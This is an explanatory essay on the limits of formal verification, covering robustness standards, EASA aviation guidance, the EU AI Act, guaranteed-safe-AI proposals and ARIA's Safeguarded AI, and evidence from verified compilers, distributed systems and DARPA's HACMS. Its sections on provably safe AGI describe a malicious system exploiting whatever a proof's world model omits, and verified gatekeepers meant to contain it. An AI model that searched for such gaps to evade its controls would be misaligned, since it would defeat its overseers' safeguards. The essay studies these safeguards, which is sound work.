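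## What do regulators and standards bodies take a proof to show?

A regulator who mistook a proof about a network for a proof that the whole system is safe could approve a dangerous product. There is no clear public case of a regulator doing this with a proof of local robustness, but approval files for aircraft and cars are mostly confidential, so there may be cases that aren't public. The standards, guidance and announcements that regulators and standards bodies publish show how they read such proofs. The technical clauses are mostly careful, and the exaggerations tend to be in introductions and news items.

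### A test sample and a domain

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes how to use formal methods to assess robustness. The usual result is a local property, which concerns one input from the test set. According to the standard, the guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset".

Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph of a car, and a verifier proves that the answer stays "car" if someone rotates the picture by up to 5 degrees. The photograph is a test sample. The domain is the set of all inputs the network is supposed to handle, described by measurable attributes. For a roadside camera, it might be every daylight picture of a vehicle between 10 and 50 metres away. If the verifier succeeds on 1,000 photographs, the result is 1,000 separate statements about rotations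 of those photographs, and none of them covers a picture of the next car the camera records.

The standard also defines a stronger test, the stability criterion, which establishes whether the output stays the same across a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". It gives training and validation data as examples of such sets. Even a certified accuracy of 100% would therefore not meet this criterion.

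The developer chooses the domain, however. In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The clause on domains uses "shall" for determining the domain by clearly defined attributes, but only "should" for making its specification sufficient for the system's task. A developer can therefore prove stability over a domain too small for the task without breaking a requirement. A buyer told that a product follows the standard still has to ask which domain the developer chose.

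The introduction is less precise than the clauses. It states that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system can maintain its performance under varying conditions, but that "proving it requires some form of formal analysis". This is correct, but a reader who stops there may conclude that a network with a proof will keep performing well in varying conditions. The introduction also describes the first step of a formal method as building a model that "precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system". Rounding alone prevents this for many networks. However, the introduction also presents formal methods as a complement to other methods and warns that a check can be inconclusive.

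Others sometimes describe the standard as more demanding than it is. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, says that ISO/IEC 24029 and two other documents recommend formal verification for high-risk systems, but the stated scope of ISO/IEC 24029-2 is only to provide a methodology for using formal methods. The paper does not overstate what the methods achieve, though, and points out that most tools solve only a local problem, around one fixed input.

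### A bearing checked on the ground

ForMuLA, a project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, is one of the best-documented attempts to fit proofs about neural networks into certification. The project, which ended with a report in April 2023, concerned a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in aircraft equipment will last.

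Maintenance staff use estimates of an engine's remaining useful life on the ground, so the stakes are lower than for a network that steers an aircraft. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that under MSG-3, the industry's method for planning maintenance, operators may rely on such monitoring only for tasks that don't affect safety. The paper describes four properties that a solver could prove about its estimator, but is careful to state that nobody has run a solver and that it makes no certification claim.

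Darren Cofer of Collins listed the properties checked in ForMuLA as stability, robustness and monotonicity (Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Monotonicity means, roughly, that the estimated life should not go up as the signs of wear increase. Aviation engineers use the other two terms differently from most researchers who verify networks. Cofer defines stability as the response to small disturbances around the data points, which is close to what researchers call local robustness, and defines robustness as the response to inputs near the edge of the conditions the network was designed for. A certificate from a machine-learning paper is therefore mainly evidence of stability in the aviation sense. An engineer who labels it "robustness" may lead colleagues to think it covers extreme conditions.

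In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023), Cofer and three co-authors describe how they verified an estimator of this kind. Their requirements were global, meaning they applied to every reading the network might receive. To use existing verifiers efficiently, the researchers replaced each requirement with a set of local properties around the points of the test set. Collins also contributed a version of the problem to VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the robustness properties in that version let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%.

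Local properties can leave most of a domain uncovered. Suppose a network has ten inputs, and each local proof covers a fifth of the range of every input. One proof then covers 0.2¹⁰ of the possible combinations, or about one in ten million, and 1,000 proofs cover at most 0.01%. Real readings cluster together, so the proofs may cover a much larger share of the readings a bearing actually produces, but that share is a statistical estimate, not a theorem. Kirov and colleagues call their set of local properties "representative", but say in a note that they leave the evidence for this, and limits on the error it introduces, to future work.

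EASA's official summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, is similarly restrained. It links formal methods to certification objectives on stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. But it says that the report "does not recommend specific methods or tools", that the tools need further development, and that networks with many inputs need more research.

EASA made a bolder claim in its news item about the project, where it said that the work had covered the identification of some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance for certification objectives". It repeated the claim in nearly the same words in *The research objectives and expected outcome*, a page about a later research project. In aviation, a means of compliance is a way of satisfying a rule, so a manufacturer could easily conclude that EASA had approved the methods. The summary supports only the weaker claim that engineers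 can apply them to those objectives. EASA overstated the usefulness of proofs in certification, but it did not claim that they had shown any aircraft to be safe.

Collins stood to gain from the stronger reading. According to Cofer's slides, one of the project's goals was to get formal methods proposed as a means of compliance, "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area". But the same slides limit the approach to simple networks with a few sensor readings as inputs, and state that complex networks can't yet meet the objectives.

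### What EASA asks for

EASA's main guidance on machine learning, a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024, lists objectives for anyone seeking approval for a system that contains a trained network. A proof might help with several of these objectives, but meeting them takes much more than a set of local certificates. The operational design domain in the table is the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work.

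| Objective | What EASA asks the applicant to do | What a local certificate adds |
|---|---|---|
| LM-12, stability | Verify that the trained network is stable over its whole operational design domain, including edge cases | Evidence for the areas around the certified inputs |
| LM-13, robustness | Verify the network in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, and on inputs from outside the domain | Evidence about small changes only |
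| IMP-06, preserved properties | Verify that converting the network for use on board has not damaged its properties | Evidence, if the verifier checks the converted network |
| IMP-07, platform | Assess how differences in hardware and software could change the network's behaviour | Nothing, unless the proof covers the arithmetic of the final platform |

Under LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but adds that at present they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It suggests using them to search for inputs that make the network fail, so that engineers can add them to the training data. Cofer's slides include such a counterexample from a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The verifier Marabou found a case in which the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance.

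EASA endorses formal methods most strongly under IMP-06, where it expects that applicants will need specific methods, "e.g. formal methods", to establish whether two versions of a network share the same properties. Proof suits that question because both versions are mathematical objects. IMP-07 deals with the problem that Jia and Rinard exposed, and EASA lists the choice of mathematical libraries among the differences to analyse.

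Some researchers give proof a stronger role in certification than EASA does. Ladner and colleagues write in their introduction that formal guarantees are "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications. Evidence for EASA's objectives on stability and robustness can also come from test cases. Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods to use for such objectives. An industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, may fill some of this gap. The abstract of a 2026 DATE keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, describes the standard as still in development and predicts that formal methods will play a large role in safety assurance.

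The concept paper isn't law. EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and warns that following it is no "warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval". But EASA wrote in its May 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements set for a particular project.

EASA is preparing binding rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In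 June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present.

In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list the second proposal among its recent publications. According to the paper, an applicant has to show that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, and the evidence needs "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment". EASA also encourages authorities to ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. A list of certified test inputs would leave most of these questions unanswered.

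NASA (2024) compiled what it calls "relevant and necessary evidence" for machine-learnt components in aircraft. "Necessary" is the right word, because it doesn't imply that the evidence is sufficient.

### Could a narrow proof satisfy the EU AI Act?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including ones that arise when they interact with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must address the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs. The article also calls for measures against attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

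A robustness certificate addresses only one of these points, adversarial examples, and only in part. It is not evidence that a system will cope with a broken sensor or a confused user.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Aviation follows a separate route. Article 108 of the Act changes the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

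"Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" are too vague for an engineer to check, so the Act relies on harmonised standards for the details. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system meeting the standard also meets the Act's duties, but only those the standard covers. ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't carry this presumption just because it is an international standard, even though ISO and IEC prepared it with the European committee on AI standards.

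The weak point is how the harmonised standards define robustness, because a narrow definition could let a narrow proof satisfy part of a broad duty on paper. Suppose a standard required only that recruitment software be certified robust on 90% of a test set, for changes within a fixed small distance. The provider, which would normally assess its own product without an outside body, could run a verifier, record 92%, and gain the presumption that the software meets the robustness requirement. The software might still rank people badly when their CVs have an unusual layout, because a different layout is not a small change. The provider's claim to comply would be correct, because the fault would lie in the standard.

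The Act contains some protection against this. Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, so the law doesn't equate compliance with safety. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it. A provider who relied on certificates could use those instructions to state the test set, the distance and the kinds of change the certificates cover.

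### Where two workshops put the conditions

Expert reports for funders and policymakers also have to state the conditions under which a proof holds. The US National Science Foundation workshop report that Murray and van Oorschot quoted did this by putting "up to modeling assumptions" in the same sentence as its claim about security.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a later workshop for researchers funded by the same foundation, and most of it is more cautious. The participants found no single concise definition of safety. They listed several meanings, including resilience to adversarial changes, keeping a machine within permitted states, and making its limits clear to its users. They criticised much work on robustness for its "narrow and artificial threat models", which restrict an attacker to small numerical changes, while real disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering the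 scene. They wanted researchers to state their assumptions, because a system can fail when an assumption is false. Some worried that designing for an exaggerated worst case could make a system too cautious and therefore less safe.

A passage in *Science of Safe AI* is much less careful. It says that worst-case guarantees from verification tools provide "strong assurance that the analyzed system behaves safely", even in the most extreme scenarios. Its examples are local robustness and the properties of the ACAS Xu networks, the same networks that Bak and Tran later steered into near-collisions in simulation. The next paragraph mentions the need for assumptions about the environment, but only as a reason why guarantees are difficult to obtain, not as a limit on what they mean. A policymaker could quote the sentence about strong assurance accurately in a briefing and still mislead readers, largely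 because the workshop report's wording omits the assumptions on which the guarantee depends.

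## Do past proofs show that advanced AI could be guaranteed safe?

Some researchers hope to use proofs to keep AI safe even if it becomes far more capable than people, and they cite verified operating systems, chips and flight software as signs that this is realistic. Those results are good evidence that computers can check large proofs about software, but weak evidence that the rest of the plan would work, because it also needs a mathematical description of the world the AI acts in and of what counts as harm.

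### Proof as the "only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest case. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person. However clever such a system becomes, they argue, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Their plan has four steps:

1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
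2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. An AI writes ordinary code to replace the neural network, with a proof that the code meets the specification.
4. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code without one.

People only have to understand the specification and trust the program that checks proofs, which can be as short as 300 lines. They don't have to understand the code or the proof.

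Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing less than a proof of safety is enough. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Because computers have a finite number of states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a malicious AGI may find it. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, since someone could in principle check every state, but the argument applies only to what the description includes. One of their examples is a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. A proof could rule out every other key, but it would not cover a burglar with a drill unless the description included drills.

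Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this problem, listing tamper detection, trustworthy sensors and a theory of provable hardware as work still to do. Yet they write that their hardware would make violations "provably physically impossible", which nobody can show until that work is finished. They compare the scheme to drug approval, in which a company has to "prove" that a drug meets safety standards, but drug companies do that with clinical trials rather than mathematical proofs.

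### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A year later both joined 15 other researchers, including Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, in a more careful proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
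- The verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The proposal needs a world model because whether an output is harmful depends on its effects. Without one, a verifier can check which dose a network outputs, but not how that dose will affect the patient.

Like every other verification result, the guarantee is conditional. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition in their definition, which requires the AI to satisfy the specification "with respect to the world model". The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but the verifier can't check this because it has only the model to work with.

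In a footnote, they show how doubt about the model weakens a perfect proof. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the AI will satisfy its specification in the real world for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and each step lasts a second, this lower limit is 90% after 1,000 steps (about 17 minutes) and 37% after 10,000 steps (less than three hours). Keeping it at 99% for a year would require an ε of about one in three billion. The system may do much better, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm. But somebody has to estimate ε from data or judgment.

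### What the precedents proved

Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's original plan came out in early 2024, before the paper. Its current director, Nora Ammann, adds further precedents in a public letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). The table lists the main ones.

| Precedent | Cited by | What it established |
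|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks of chip designs | Tegmark and Omohundro | A design has particular written properties |
| The seL4 kernel | Tegmark and Omohundro; Ammann | The code follows its specification, under published assumptions |
| Dafny, a programming language with a verifier | Tegmark and Omohundro | A program meets the specification that its user supplied |
| The Ethereum blockchain | Tegmark and Omohundro | Partial results, still incomplete in 2023 |
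| Controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars | Dalrymple and colleagues | Engineers can build a world model by hand where they know or control the surroundings |
| zlib, a file-compression library, rewritten in Lean | Ammann | Decompressing a compressed file returns the original |
| Helicopter software from a DARPA programme | Ammann | Expert attackers failed to break software with verified parts |

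Most of these results concern things that people designed and could describe completely. They support the verifier part of the proposal but provide little evidence about the other two. Even a specification that looks complete can omit important requirements. For example, a program that "compressed" files by copying them unchanged would also satisfy the zlib theorem.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, which counts against their case. They also draw an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is an excellent argument for mathematical modelling, but the evidence for it comes from counting collapsed bridges, not from a proof.

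### Biology, missing data and the machine on the bench

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that run only with a proof of safety. To prove that a new sequence can't hurt anyone, a verifier would need rules for what the sequence does inside a body, and biology has no complete set of such rules. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one of the simplest living cells for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated than the one they simulated.

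A prediction needs accurate data about the starting conditions as well as perfect rules. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in another footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Those facts are hard to collect. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

Even if the manufacturer has a proof, the buyer still has to know that it applies to the machine they received. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite a chip with a hidden capacitor that opens a back door once a rare instruction has charged it enough. A buyer could recheck every line of the proof without finding the back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all.

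An older objection seems weaker. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories of physics are extremely accurate within known limits, and that the specification can forbid the system from leaving those limits. Modelling cells and people is a much more immediate difficulty than accounting for new physics.

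### How far the replies go

The main reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a warehouse robot's model can let a worker move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, without predicting where the worker will walk. The proof then covers every path within that limit. A robot that takes half a second to stop must allow for a metre of movement by the worker, on top of its own stopping distance. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in general as capable of a set of behaviours and requiring the verifier to show that the AI is safe for each of them.

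Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's driving model, shows how a proof's assumptions about other people's behaviour can be too narrow or too broad. The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than the model allows, while allowing for the worst case can require a gap of more than 700 metres. Walking speed has an obvious limit, but it's hard to think of a similar one for what people might do after reading a chatbot's advice. Assumptions broad enough to cover everything would include people using harmless advice to do harm, and the verifier would have to reject almost every answer.

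Proponents can also choose easier specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. This takes a list of prohibited sequences and a program that compares each order with it, so the objection about simulating bodies doesn't apply. But such a machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. The objection does apply to another example in the same paper, an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound.

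Tegmark and Omohundro likewise call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But an intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. People might also be unable to interpret the AI's own world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves suspect that a model of human behaviour can't be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

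They are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so that a regulator can challenge them. They also propose monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, keeping a backup ready to take over, and approving the AI for limited periods, which keeps *n* small. None of this needs an absolute guarantee, and they recommend combining it with testing.

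### The same proposals in announcements and interviews

The abstract of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the condition "relative to the world model", but the name "guaranteed safe AI" omits it. The University of Oxford (2025) also left it out of a sentence announcing that nine teams would develop methods "to provide quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems". The university's description of one project does mention that the team will use probabilistic models of business processes.

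In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that DARPA "proved a decade ago" that verified software can be made "meaningfully secure". The claim is modest, but "proved" means "demonstrated" here. Dalrymple also said that an AI writing proofs has to establish correctness "for all cases", but a proof covers only the cases in the model.

Ammann's wording varies with the audience. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that "formally verified components" of real systems, including a helicopter, held up under attack. In the letter, Ammann calls the components "formally verified flight-control software" and writes that attackers facing bug-free code "would find nothing to get started with". Ammann also asks about code that "probably" has no such bugs, apparently a slip for the stronger claim "provably". At the end of the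 letter, Ammann does add that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions.

### When proofs are cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted in 2023 that AI would soon find proofs faster than people could. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson noted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that some came with proofs checked in Lean, and that people understood almost none of them yet. Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

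Costs have fallen too. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten long-standing problems that it solved in the summer, although it did not report how many attempts failed (Willison, 2026). By comparison, the seL4 proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to Ammann's letter. The objection that verification costs too much is therefore now much weaker.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however. Mathematicians had agreed for generations on what the Riemann hypothesis states. To trust the new proof, a reader has to check that the statement in Lean matches the familiar one, but the computer can check the 17.4 million lines. The hypothesis is also about numbers, so there is no risk of describing a physical system incorrectly.

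An engineer who wants to prove that a hospital robot is safe has no agreed statement of what "safe" means. An AI can prove that the robot meets a bad specification as easily as a good one, and sometimes more easily. If the assumptions contradict each other, it can prove anything, as in one of Kobeissi's demonstrations. The success rates in Ammann's letter measure only how often AI meets a specification it is given. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, AI models produced verified code for 82%, 44% and 27% of the tasks, depending on the proof language, but the benchmark supplied the specifications.

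AI can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise drafts and to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Somebody still has to decide which candidate is right. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) discusses a similar decision for mathematicians, who still have to choose which problems are worth solving. Choosing a poor specification is more serious than choosing a poor problem, because it can lead to injury and not just wasted effort.

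Ammann draws the same practical conclusion in the thesis. As proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the programme is funding tools that help people examine them. The thesis also lists an unsolved problem that the critics raise about physical machines: how an outsider can know that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question".

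### What Safeguarded AI is doing now

The aims of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme have narrowed. In April 2025, ARIA promised on the programme's web page to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

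ARIA dropped much of this plan between late 2025 and May 2026. It cancelled a project to train specialised AI because ordinary models were improving quickly, and moved the £18 million to software tools. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann explains that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to help many AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity.

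This brings the programme closer to the precedents, which are mostly about software and hardware. ARIA gives the pace of AI progress as its main reason, and energy grids and medical devices remain on the list of later targets, so this isn't an admission that world models are impossible. The thesis does suggest, though, that verification of climate and epidemic models may have to check consistency instead of correctness.

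The results so far are preliminary. The December 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. The theory teams are working towards a "dissertation-length definition" of languages for world models, specifications and proofs, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help verify production software and hardware, such as code on millions of Android devices. Ammann's call for proposals set eight-week cycles, with an independent team attacking the results in each one. The programme ends in late 2027.

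## How much does a proof lower the chance of failure?

The teams that attack the results of Ammann's cybersecurity projects will help to show what proofs are worth in practice. Researchers have already tested a verified compiler, verified servers and verified aircraft software, and the parts with proofs did very well. Concluding from the long lists of assumptions that a proof is worth little therefore also misreports the evidence. The size of the benefit is harder to establish. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether it is practical to build systems with machine-checked proofs.

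### A verified compiler among ten others

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a mistake in the translation can silently break a correct program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran all the versions and compared the results, so they didn't need to know the correct one in advance. A compiler whose version disagreed with the majority was probably wrong.

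Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated C programs, found more than 325 bugs that were reported to 11 compiler teams over three years. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith still found six wrong translations in CompCert's front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. In one of them, CompCert got a comparison with −1 wrong because it treated the number as unsigned. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor left out the size limit on a 16-bit field, so the compiler could put a number there that was too big to fit. The assembler rejected those instructions, so they never ran.

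A compiler's middle end rewrites a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle end of every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011 CompCert's main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end, and the researchers could no longer make the development version produce wrong code, even with about six years of processor time.

This is unusually good evidence, because the same test found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert and in every competitor. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the proof. CompCert's developer may have been more careful than most. CompCert also optimizes only lightly, which leaves fewer places for mistakes, and the code it produces runs 12% slower than code from GCC, a leading free compiler, at a common setting. Csmith's programs contain no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the test didn't check how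 CompCert handles them.

Testing can also remove bugs. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions of LLVM, another free compiler, the rate of wrong translations fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. Over the same period, LLVM's developers were fixing bugs that Csmith had found. For programs like Csmith's, switching from LLVM 2.8 to a verified compiler could have prevented very few wrong translations.

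### Sixteen bugs, none in the protocols

Large online services keep copies of their data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages get lost or machines crash, and such protocols are hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, disrupting the network and disks on purpose, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

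| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specification and its tests | 2 | The specification lets a server carry out one request twice |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. IronFleet's developers disputed one of the 16 bugs found elsewhere. They did not consider the repeated request a bug because they understood the property they had proved differently.

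Two faults in IronFleet's tools together caused every program to pass as verified, even one that asserted something false. The package included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The build tool then stopped reading the output before it reached the crash report. The developers have since fixed both faults.

Fonseca and colleagues also went through a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the bug counts directly, since the unverified systems are far larger products with many more features and users. None of the verified prototypes ran several threads at once within a server, and multithreading makes programs much harder to get right.

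The 12 protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the 555 reports, while 390 reports concerned data storage and management tools. Even a perfect proof of the protocols would have left about 98% of the reported bugs in place, though a protocol bug can do more damage than most.

A proof gives its full benefit only if it covers the code. Antithesis, which sells software testing, points out that programs based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification, still have bugs because people make mistakes turning the specification into code. Two of the four unverified systems use Raft, and together they had three protocol bugs. Verdi also uses Raft, but its proof covers the code that implements the protocol.

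Such results are easy to understate. Soon after the study appeared, José Miguel Faria (2017) objected on a mailing list for safety engineers, in the thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that a passage quoted from the study was misleading without the finding that the protocols had no known bugs. Derek Jones (2017) agreed and admitted to having "let the snake oil salesmen in formal methods drag me down". He then raised a better objection, that the study doesn't compare proof with other techniques given the same resources. A team that put those resources into testing might also have removed most of the protocol bugs.

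### When an AI writes the code and the proof

Fonseca and colleagues use redundancy to explain why no bugs were found in the protocols. A verified part can violate its intended properties only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a matching mistake that hides it. Two matching mistakes are much less likely than one, as long as they have separate causes.

That condition is less likely to hold when one AI system writes both the code and the specification. If the system misunderstands what a hospital means by "daily dose", it can repeat the mistake in both, and the proof will succeed. The benchmark figures in Ammann's letter don't measure this risk, because the specifications came with the benchmark. A more informative experiment would be to give AI systems only an informal description, have them write verified and unverified programs at equal cost, and have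 other people test both.

### Attackers with the source code

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested verified software against people trying to break it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional attackers began with six weeks of unrestricted access to several vehicles, including their documents and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The attackers could take over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and sending their own commands.

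Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it never misuses memory in the ways that many attacks exploit, that it discards every message without valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The attackers had another six weeks, again with the source code and design documents, and failed to break in by radio. The rules barred hardware attacks and physical access.

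In the next phase, the researchers gave the attackers full administrator rights in one section of the quadcopter's main computer. That section ran Linux and the camera software, and the seL4 kernel kept it apart from the rest of the computer. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the camera software but could not disrupt the flight. They also failed to get out of the same kind of section on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter.

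In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a February 2017 helicopter flight with a safety pilot on board. The helicopter was attacked by rogue camera software and by a virus from a USB stick used in maintenance, but neither affected its safe operation. They say that most of the software was not verified and that there was no proof of the whole system's security. Their argument for the quadcopter assumed that the encryption was strong and correctly programmed, and it excluded radio jamming.

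The HACMS results can't separate the effect of the proofs from that of the redesign. According to Fisher and colleagues, the original quadcopter had no security. The researchers gave it a new processor, rewrote much of its software in a safer language and made it check the sender of each command. That check alone might have stopped the first takeover, and it doesn't need a proof. Measuring what the proofs added would require giving the attackers a quadcopter with the same redesign but an unverified kernel.

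The number of trials is also small. If each attack had a 45% chance of success, five attacks would all fail about one time in 20. The results therefore fit a wide range of failure rates, especially since other attackers might have more time or skill.

Fisher and colleagues warned that verification results apply only if the assumptions hold, and that the guarantees may be weaker than people need. But DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) states that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing it shouldn't, "implies someone cannot hack it". This overstates the results of DARPA's own programme, because an attacker who steals valid credentials or tampers with the hardware can get past software that meets its specification.

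### The probability of perfection

None of these studies gives a figure for how much a proof lowers the chance of failure. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, proposed a way to calculate one from separate estimates, which Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, applies to formal verification. A program is "perfect" in this sense if it will never fail, however long people use it. This is more than meeting a specification, because the specification may be wrong. Since a perfect program never fails, only imperfect ones contribute to the chance of failure:

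P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

The last term is the chance that the program fails on a particular use, given that it has a fault. A proof can lower the chance that the program has a fault, while testing can show that any remaining fault rarely causes a failure.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hospital's verified search for drug doses has a 0.01 chance of containing a fault, and that a faulty search fails on 0.001 of its lookups. The chance that a lookup fails is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

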